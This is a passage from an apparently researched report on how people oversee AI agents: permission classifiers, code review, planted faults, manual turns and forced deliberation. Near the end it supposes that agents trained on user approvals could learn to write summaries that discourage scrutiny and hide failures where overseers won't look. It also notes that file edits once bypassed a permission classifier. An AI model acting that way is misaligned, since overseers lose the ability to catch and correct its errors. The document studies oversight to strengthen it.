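The main argument for automatic review is that few people do that. The classifier's block rate in the experiment stayed level however long the session lasted. For the quarter of sessions that used to start in bypass mode, even an imperfect check is an improvement. In the experiment, the testers missed 86% of dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%. At those rates, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more of them got through than under human review. This matters because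 auto mode lets agents work for longer without a break, which gives them more opportunities to do damage.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is encouraging, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode, its percentage would be lower without any reduction in serious harm.

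An independent study by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or acceptable risk were not. It found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%, partly because file edits bypassed the classifier. Because the tasks were chosen to be ambiguous, that rate doesn't apply to everyday use, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. But vague instructions are common, and an agent can do damage by editing files as well as by running commands.

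Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, object to letting an AI model decide permissions at all. They reviewed 21 permission systems from research papers and open-source projects, along with commercial agents. Commercial agents tend to offer AI review as the only alternative to constant prompts, and users can't always control how it decides. A fixed rule produces the same result every time, and anyone can read it. When a classifier wrongly allows a deletion, nobody has approved the action, and the reason can be hard to find. Michael and Roesner want systems that enforce precise rules with little work from the user, but they found few that do both.

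Automatic review may also make people's remaining work harder, much as Bainbridge warned about automation in general. The remaining failures will tend to be actions that looked authorised, and the experiment suggests that people are bad at spotting what the classifier misses. Nobody appears to have measured whether people check an agent's work less in the months after they start using auto mode.

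The developer Simon Willison accepted on his blog in August 2026 that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to the data and tools that could cause serious harm. An agent without a password for the live database can't delete it, however inattentive its overseer is. But somebody has to set up these limits and loosen them whenever a task needs more access, and each request for more access is another permission prompt.

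## Working alongside an AI agent and checking its finished work

Overseeing an agent involves more than answering permission prompts, and much of the work comes before the agent starts or after it finishes. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents and found four kinds of work.

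| When | What developers do | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before giving the agent a task | Forbid certain actions and write standing instructions about the project | They know little about how the agent works, and some just keep the default settings |
| Before the agent starts on the task | Draft a plan with it, split the task into pieces, write a key part of the code | They can't tell in advance how much detail the agent needs |
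| While the agent works | Read its log, pause it or stop it | Attempts to redirect it often fail |
| After it finishes | Read the changes, run tests, ask for fixes | They didn't write the code, and each fix needs a new review |

One developer kept updating a list of things the agent must never delete. Software can enforce such a list, so it is a stronger safeguard than written instructions, which the agent may ignore.

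The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never set out to read its reasoning. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Growing trust may also be a reason. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, about a quarter of survey respondents said they watched which files an agent read, but interviewees tended to monitor the agent less as they became more confident in it.

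Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and developers may now give agents much longer tasks, which would make a quick glance at the log even less adequate.

### Planning the work together

One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent entirely alone. It would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, then lose track of it hours later and make a different one elsewhere. To prevent this, developers draft a plan with the agent, then question and revise it. One asked an agent why it proposed two classes (units of code) and why it had arranged the folders that way. Another wrote the few crucial lines by hand when the agent kept misunderstanding what was needed.

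This is probably as close as most developers come to sharing control with an agent, but it doesn't meet de Winter and colleagues' definition. The developer and agent take turns working on the plan, and then the agent carries it out alone. An hour later, the developer knows what the plan was but not what the agent is doing.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies built around a plan, but these strategies did less to help people correct such actions once they were visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment called for their judgement.

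Planning therefore seems to work more by preventing mistakes than by making people better at catching them. That is still valuable, because it leaves overseers with fewer mistakes to catch. But with 48 people and four strategies, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in catching mistakes.

Joint planning may not teach people when to trust an agent either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning didn't lead to appropriate trust, where people accept correct results and reject wrong ones. The 39% rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that people do engage with plans, but an agent can still carry out a sound plan incorrectly.

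### Correcting an agent midway

Correcting an AI agent is often much less smooth than correcting a car with haptic guidance, where the driver can push the wheel a little and the automation carries on. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that giving an agent the right information partway through didn't get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

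*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions from 707 software projects, includes a similar case. An agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections, because it didn't check its assumptions before editing. *SWE-chat* sorts users' pushback into corrections, rejections of the agent's work and reports that something is broken. The last two are closer to review than to steering, because they can come only after the agent has produced something. One session doesn't show how often corrections fail. But if developers expect a correction to mean starting over, they have a reason to put it off, much as drivers may hesitate to steer if doing so switches off the automation.

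Some interfaces make it easier to step in. Magentic-UI, an experimental interface for agents that use the web, lets people edit the plan, take over the browser at any time and approve consequential actions. Taking over the browser is still traded control, but switching to the person and back can be quick. People who tried the interface also wanted to return to the step where an error had occurred, change it and have the agent continue from there.

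*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which analyses users' accounts of failed delegation, recommends organising an agent's progress by goal instead of listing every action in order. Users would then oversee changes to the plan they had agreed with the agent, rather than approve each step. They could correct the plan during the work, which is closer to shared control than agreeing on it only once. This would help only if the agent or its software could detect when the work had departed from the plan.

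### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern. Dark patterns are designs that push users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on the other eight, where their only role was to watch and object.

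The supervisors watched recordings of Operator. They could pause the video, approve by letting it play, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. They couldn't take over and complete the task another way, so the experiment tested passive monitoring with a veto.

People avoided ten of the 16 patterns more often when supervising than when working alone, did equally well on four and did worse on two. Averaged over the patterns, they avoided the manipulation 85% of the time when supervising and 72% when working alone.

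Much of this improvement may be due to Operator rather than its supervisors. In an earlier phase without human supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five.

| Patterns | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that Operator avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
| The five on which Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

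Supervision helped more on the five harder patterns, but people still fell for nearly half of them. Some of the improvement came from caution. People often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. They could avoid a manipulation without noticing it, but they left the task unfinished.

Supervisors also seem to have noticed less of each page. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several said they looked only at the product Operator had selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. An overseer can therefore watch every action an agent takes and still miss a better option or a warning elsewhere on the page.

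Only about 10 to 12 people saw each pattern in each condition, so the results for individual patterns are very uncertain. The difference between 66% and 59% is also small. Participants watched a recording with fictional personal details, so they had little reason to worry about what the agent disclosed.

### Shortcuts in reviewing finished work

Developers talked more about reviewing finished work than about any other kind of oversight. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by looking only at its results, and need to assess its actions while it is still running. Few of the developers did this, so most had to rely on the final review to catch any error their planning hadn't prevented.

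They reviewed more carefully when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code in a larger system, because colleagues would need to know exactly how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration, which works as long as nobody later turns them into products.

Reviewing an agent's code is slow because the reviewer didn't write it. One developer spent quite a while working out where to make a tiny change, such as to the text size. If the reviewer asks for a fix, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the reviewer has to read everything again.

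Developers therefore take shortcuts, such as checking the plan and assuming the agent followed it, or skimming the agent's summary or the names of the new functions. Some trust the agent more when the subject is unfamiliar, although this is when they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, decided it "looked legit", and released it. Another gave the same request to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed, which is reasonable only if the two agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

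Developers also treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct. One said that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee that the tests fully captured what was wanted, but that is hard to guarantee. For *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) created 500 changes to software that altered its documented behaviour while the existing tests still passed. For example, such a change might make a program that should count only exact matches as correct start accepting similar answers, so its scores mean something different. The changes show how much a test suite can miss, but not how often agents make such errors, because the researchers designed the changes to pass.

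Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That may be true, but the employer or the public may still expect the developer to answer for missed errors. Passi and Singh warn that users risk becoming "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures that the design of the agent or the workplace helped to cause.

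### Code that looks fine

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch a mistake in code that passes its tests. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. For each task, the agent wrote a function, which they could read, edit, run on their own examples or ask the agent about. Before handing it in, they had to run tests whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions included a warning that these tests covered only basic functionality.

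Each person did two rounds of three tasks, in varying order. In every round, one of the agent's functions was correct, one had a silent defect that the tests missed, and one had an obvious defect that made the tests fail and triggered a comment explaining the problem.

In one task, the function had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds. The silent defect was that it ignored the refunds. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

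People fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in the code (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the defect, averaging 4.30 in the first round compared with 4.12 when they had not. An employer would therefore learn very little by asking overseers whether they are sure.

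Dissanayake and colleagues went through people's messages, tests and edits to find out where each check had failed.

| How far people got with the silent defect | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
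| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by this or another route | 10 | 18 |

Almost everybody checked something, so few of the misses were due to people accepting the code unchecked. In about a third of the tasks, the checks were too general to help. People reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own work without saying what to look for. In five tasks, they had a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. In most of these cases, a log of how many tests the overseer ran would have made them look diligent.

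In the second round, people aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often and their average confidence hardly changed. Between the rounds, they had seen how their first three solutions performed. One person who had failed a task despite feeling confident suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. This fits Mackworth's finding that telling people how they were doing helped them keep watch. However, everyone saw their results, so the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

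The overall catch rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Only one person in 12 fixed the hardest, which merged gym classes that ran back to back, while nine in 12 fixed the one with the refunds. Skill also mattered, with the six beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects they met and the seven advanced programmers fixing 57%. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than others, which suggests that frequent use of agents doesn't by itself teach people to check the agents' work.

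The agent in this experiment got two of every three functions wrong, so it wasn't mostly reliable, and people saw this when the tests failed. With a better agent, defects would be rarer, and the evidence on rare targets suggests that people would miss a larger share of them. But some participants put in less effort because nothing was at stake, and they might check more carefully at work.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

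Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One had stopped checking closely until an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". The experiment offers some evidence on how long such renewed attention lasts. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task containing it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the two.

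If this pattern is real, a single success was enough to undo the effect of a failure. A mostly reliable agent may succeed hundreds of times between failures, so a visible failure would give its overseer little protection.

But the samples are very small, with the 24 cases coming from 12 people and the 11 cases from six. Even if every case were independent, one success in 11 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 41%, and the uncertainty is greater because nearly everyone contributed two cases. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The tasks also differed in difficulty, though the difference in results remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

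Another comparison gives more reason to doubt that visible failures make people more careful. Within the same round, people fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40% of those that came after it. If failures had this effect, the second figure should be noticeably higher, unless the effect disappears almost at once. This comparison is imperfect too, because everyone had already seen a visible failure before the second round. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

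### Pauses, eyes and heartbeats

The participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured their heart rate and breathing. The researchers also recorded typing and cursor movements. The absence of typing was the most informative of these signals. People spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the silent defect and 43% when they didn't. They also spent longer on the task when they fixed the defect, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8.

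This makes sense, because a person reading code or thinking about what could go wrong isn't typing. But pauses can also have other causes. Someone who finds a defect has to get it fixed and test the new version, so some of the extra time may have come after the defect was found and not helped to find it. People may also have spent some of the pauses waiting for the agent.

Gaze was a much poorer guide to whether people fixed a defect. Overall, people who fixed a defect shifted their eyes less often. But the pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, whose eyes came to rest slightly more often in the task where they succeeded. Heart rate and breathing didn't differ reliably between success and failure, or between correct and defective code.

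People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence. The ratings averaged 3.49 out of 5 when people missed a silent defect and 4.14 when they fixed it. They were of little use for comparing people, but a person who reported checking more thoroughly than usual had generally spent longer and run more tests. An interface could ask for this rating after each task and suggest another look when it was low for that person. However, people would soon learn to give high ratings if the ratings had consequences.

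### Making the agent's work easier to check

A clearer record of an agent's work might help people who struggle to find errors in it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, people used Magentic-UI to run three tasks at once. Its log lists every step and summarizes each stage, and people found it long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Like this task, much of what people ask of agents produces an answer that looks precise but depends on a guessed number.

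In the second study, people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Still, people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which is the same shortcut as trusting the plan.

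The third study compared the ordinary log with a new interface that added a list of assumptions and a list of requirements, each requirement marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Clicking on an item in either list led to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. The counts in the table are inferred from the published averages.

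| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence after missing a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but they caught the same number. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary log. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, which could make them less likely to recheck them.

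The green ticks may partly explain the rise in misplaced confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. With only 12 participants, these differences are uncertain. The 95% interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also search the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. Few people would do that in everyday use, because the agent is supposed to save them the work.

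Sun and colleagues try to reduce how much people have to check. Their software organises the evidence of what an agent did, and an AI model then picks out the decisions that a user should verify. They tested it with eight models, partly on real coding sessions in which users had later objected to something the agent did. In most settings, the models identified such decisions better with the organised evidence than with the raw record. This could direct a reviewer to a price the agent estimated or a scoring rule it changed, which they would otherwise skim past. But the experiments didn't test how people would use the models' findings. Reviewers might pay even less attention than before to decisions that the model fails to flag.

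## Planted faults, turns at manual work and forced deliberation

Passive monitoring, permission prompts and final reviews all depend on a person who keeps looking for faults when there are hardly any to find. Employers can plant faults so there are more to find, hand part of the work back to the person from time to time, or require people to think about a decision before they see the AI's answer. They can add any of these measures to an existing design, but the evidence for them comes mostly from work other than supervising AI agents.

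### Fake threats in real bags

Airport screeners almost never see a bomb in the X-ray images of bags they check. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 remark by Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

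*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a European airport whose software aimed to insert fake threats into the X-ray images of 2.9% of cabin bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. A screener who misses a fake threat also gets a message (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

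Screeners get no message when they correctly pass a harmless bag. This probably helps, because feedback after every answer strengthened the effect of rarity in the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined. Feedback on planted threats should instead make threats seem more common.

Airports also use plants to judge their staff, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on plants with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on plants had nearly 50% higher odds of finding it, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores therefore partly reflect how well screeners find real items, but they overstate it, because screeners caught a higher share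 of plants than of smuggled items.

Scoring one person reliably takes many plants. Buser and colleagues calculated that a screener needed to see about 214 on average before 80% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. If agent overseers vary as much as screeners do, a programmer who reviews 200 actions a day and sees four plants would need about 11 weeks to reach that number. After one week, a programmer who had caught 12 of 20 plants could have a true catch rate anywhere from 36% to 81%.

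### Whether plants improve detection

A test can measure screeners' performance well without improving it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports that hadn't. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and detailed performance data are secret.

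Becker and colleagues ran four laboratory experiments. In the first, students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. Adding 50 displays that each contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two possible targets, planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%.

The benefit didn't extend to targets that were never planted. When people had to look for both T and O but every plant was the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking showed that plants didn't make people inspect more of the display, but people looked first at shapes that resembled the most common plant, which may explain the result. A company that plants only dangerous deletions may therefore make its overseers better at catching deletions but no better at catching data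 leaks.

Planted faults may help overseers find real faults of a different kind if people already think of both as belonging to one category. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for any tool. Including some tools frequently helped them find a rare one, but including water bottles frequently didn't help people find guns. Irreversible actions might be such a category for agent overseers, though nobody seems to have tested this.

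Chen and Howe's own results are less encouraging. In simulated breast screening, they compared having two people examine every image with having one person do it and spend the time saved on images with planted tumours. The planted tumours raised the share of images containing a tumour from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, people shown them probably caught more tumours, but their false alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20%. Their ability to tell tumours from harmless spots didn't improve, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

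False alarms stayed rare in Becker's experiments, perhaps because a T is easy to recognise once you look at it. Deciding whether a command is harmful is often more like judging an ambiguous spot, so overseers of agents would probably raise more false alarms too.

Employers could also plant many faults in a short burst. In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin describes an experiment in which airport agents searched several sets of images, one of them full of threats. The agents were better at detecting threats in that set, and the improvement carried over when threats became rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues had tried in an earlier study, only bursts with feedback increased detection. The bursts also increased false alarms, and Chen and Howe say the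 effect wears off within a few dozen images.

The laboratory experiments used planted targets far more often than most employers would accept. Becker's first experiment raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, whereas airports plant threats in about 1% to 4% of bags. The results therefore can't show whether planting one fault in every 50 actions is enough to keep people looking.

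### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are harmful, a rate of 1 in 1,000. An employer wants the reviewer to meet a fault in 1 of every 50 actions. The number of plants it needs is:

plants per real action = (r − p) / (1 − r)

If p is the real failure rate and r is the fault rate the reviewer should see, the number of planted faults needed per real action is (r − p)/(1 − r). With p at 0.001 and r at 0.02, this is 0.0194, or 194 planted faults per 10,000 real actions. The reviewer then sees 204 faults among 10,194 actions, and 95% of those faults are planted.

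The effect of planting faults depends on how the reviewer behaved before. The table compares three thresholds for objecting to an action, using the reviewer from the earlier example, with a d′ of 2. Each false alarm costs $2 and each miss costs $500. At the first threshold, the reviewer catches 5% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 or more prompts. The other two are the best thresholds if 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50 actions is harmful. The costs exclude time spent on the planted faults.

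| Reviewer's threshold | Real faults missed, out of 10 | Harmless actions stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches only 5% of faults | 9.5 | 1 | $4,750 |
| Best for 1 in 1,000 | 3.8 | 450 | $2,800 |
| Best for 1 in 50 | 0.3 | 4,260 | $8,700 |

Planted faults are useful if they move a reviewer from the first row to the second. But a reviewer who adjusts fully to the higher fault rate moves to the third row, stopping 43% of harmless actions and costing the employer more than a reviewer who hardly looks. Moving from the second row to the third saves money only if a missed fault costs more than about $2,200. Planting many faults therefore suits work where a single mistake is very expensive, and a lower rate is probably better elsewhere.

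The calculation also assumes that planted faults look like real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their own airport and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected into bags.

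Suppose a reviewer recognises a third of the plants and catches 40% of all other faults. They score 60% on plants, so the employer overestimates their real catch rate by half. Recognised plants also don't make faults seem more common. The rate of faults that seem real falls from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 73, and if the reviewer can recognise every plant, it returns to 1 in 1,000. They can then score perfectly on plants without looking for danger, much as drivers learn to nudge a steering wheel to pass an attention check.

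This may have happened to some extent at the airport in Buser's study, where screeners' average score on planted images rose over four years. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to know the images, and the data can't separate these explanations.

### Plants in AI output

In its Claude Code experiment, Anthropic also planted dangerous commands, but each tester saw only one, so the results couldn't show whether planting them regularly would make people look more closely.

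*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes another use of planted errors, in a chatbot course for children. Each child wrote instructions for a chatbot, and a separate AI model graded the instructions. If they were vague or incoherent, the software rewrote the chatbot's answers to be fluent but wrong, without telling the child. The errors stopped once the instructions improved. Software can therefore generate plausible errors automatically, which would help with the problem of familiar images. But the children were learning about unreliable AI, so the study isn't evidence about adults who review mostly correct work for months.

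A company could test planted faults directly by giving them regularly, with feedback, to a random half of its programmers, then seeing which half catches more faults of kinds it had never planted. It would also have to count false alarms, because programmers could otherwise score well by rejecting everything.

Planted bugs need more care than fake threats in X-ray images, because a fake gun disappears when the screener presses the button, but a planted bug is a real bug as long as it stays in the code. The company needs to record every planted bug and have software remove each one, whether or not the reviewer found it. Reviewers may also relax too soon. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no fake threat. They also recommend frequent covert tests, because these teach screeners to expect threats that the software didn't add.

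### Taking the work back for a while

People lose track of automated work partly because they no longer do it, so an obvious remedy is to have them do some of it again. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). They used the same kind of flight simulation as in the 1993 complacency experiment, in which an automated system managed the engines. Midway through the second of three 30-minute sessions, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then returned it to the automation. In another group, only the members who had been monitoring poorly did this. Control groups kept the automation on throughout.

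Everyone was poor at detecting automation failures for the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more failures during the remaining 40 minutes. This is some of the best evidence for any of the measures here, because the failures were in automation that people were supposed to be supervising. But the experiment lasted only an hour and a half, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts or how often somebody would need a turn in an ordinary working week.

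The manual turn added little time in the simulator because people could do the engine task about as fast as the automation. Taking work back from an AI agent may add much more. If reviewing an agent's solution takes five minutes and writing it by hand takes an hour, doing one task in 20 by hand raises the time for all 20 from 100 minutes to 155. An employer could limit the added time by reserving manual work for the parts of a project where a mistake would do the most damage, which the programmer would then know best.

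Turns at manual work might also preserve skill, which fades more slowly than awareness of a task. Hallsworth cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected at high altitude. One of the pilots put the plane into a stall, and Hallsworth attributes the crew's failure to recover partly to their not having used the necessary skills for years. But we can't separate the effects of lost skill from those of confusion and stress in a single accident, and direct evidence that automation erodes manual skill has long been scarce.

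*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out polyps during the procedure. It compares colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

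A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. It compared two periods, so a change in workload or patients could explain some of the difference. Only 19 doctors took part, all experienced. They may also have searched less carefully because they were used to having help, and that lapse in attention might disappear after a few weeks without the AI. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to regular periods of unaided work, then compare how well both groups do with the AI off.

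### Thinking before seeing the answer

An overseer who sees an AI's answer first tends to judge whether it looks reasonable, which takes less effort than working out what the answer should be. Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people work out more of the answer themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people, who chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal using advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

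In one design, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's and could then change it. In another, they had to wait for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. With the three designs combined, people followed wrong advice less often than others who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this over-reliance most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need it least.

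Users' dislike of a safeguard is a practical problem because most of them can switch it off or choose another product. Many Claude Code users had already turned off permission prompts, which take much less effort than making a decision themselves.

More recent studies suggest the effect depends on the situation. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-time tradeoffs in AI-assisted decision making under time pressure*, gave people logic puzzles and found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI assistance were most useful. People who tended to over-rely on the AI also used each kind differently from those who didn't. Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025), in *Enhancing critical thinking in generative AI search with metacognitive prompts*, had 40 students search with an AI tool that prompted them to pause and reflect. The students explored more topics and asked deeper follow-up questions,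 which is a sign of engagement. The study didn't test whether they caught more of the AI's errors.

Simply slowing people down seems to do little. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to help people find rare targets, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. When researchers instead asked people which item most resembled the target, rather than whether a target was present, people no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. But people answering this question pick a suspect every time, and when a later experiment added a second question about whether the suspect really was a target, the extra misses came back.

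The equivalent for an agent's overseer would be to have them say which of the last 40 actions would do the most damage if it were wrong. They would at least have to compare the actions, but the second experiment suggests they might still find the right one and then decide it was fine.

Deciding first is harder with agents than with meals, because a person who had to write each command before seeing the agent's would not need the agent. They could predict the result instead. Grigorev could have written down roughly how many resources the cleanup should delete before it ran, and software could have compared that number with the contents of the state file. This takes seconds, and a large mismatch would be much harder to overlook than a plausible command.

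### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth found that a half-hour break restored people's performance at keeping watch, and airports now routinely give screeners breaks from inspecting images. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that period. At the airport in Buser's study, screeners rotated between four positions at the checkpoint. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study that used planted threats to track screeners' performance at work. When the workload was high, their hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster.

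That supports limits on long sessions but doesn't identify 20 minutes as the right limit. Rotation could also do harm when people supervise agents, because someone who takes over halfway through a task doesn't know what the agent has already done. A new screener doesn't have this problem, since each bag is a separate case. Changing overseers between tasks would be safer.

Some overseers may need less to do and others more. Hallsworth describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, in which people who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, because people who did more of it may have had busier jobs. Hallsworth suggests limiting how many AI systems one person supervises and setting aside part of the day for other work. But a compliance officer who approves nearly everything has too little to think about,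 and spending time on other work won't make the reviewing more interesting.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes the ability to oversee

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's point about lost practice to AI agents. They argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it, because the agents take over the work that maintains their supervisors' expertise and critical judgement.

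Training could make the problem worse. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems on signs of user satisfaction, such as whether users approve an action. When a tired overseer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary, the company counts that as a success. Over time, the agent learns to write more summaries that discourage scrutiny, even though nobody intended this. An agent that could predict which parts of its work its overseer wouldn't inspect might also hide its failures in those parts.

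This loop is plausible but remains a prediction. The evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for declining ability comes largely from people who use AI to study or write, and from developers' own accounts. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That may only mean they did less of the writing, and it doesn't show that they would write or judge essays worse afterwards. To test the main claim, researchers would have to follow overseers for months and compare how many faults they catch at the beginning and the end.

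Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies and recommend combining them. The evidence for them varies widely.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Plant faults, and respond to misses with a break, rotation or retraining | Plants improve visual search for similar targets, sometimes with more false alarms; the evidence with agents measures attention but doesn't show improvement |
| Have people regularly do the task unaided | Ten minutes of manual work improved monitoring in a flight simulator; long-term effects on skill are uncertain |
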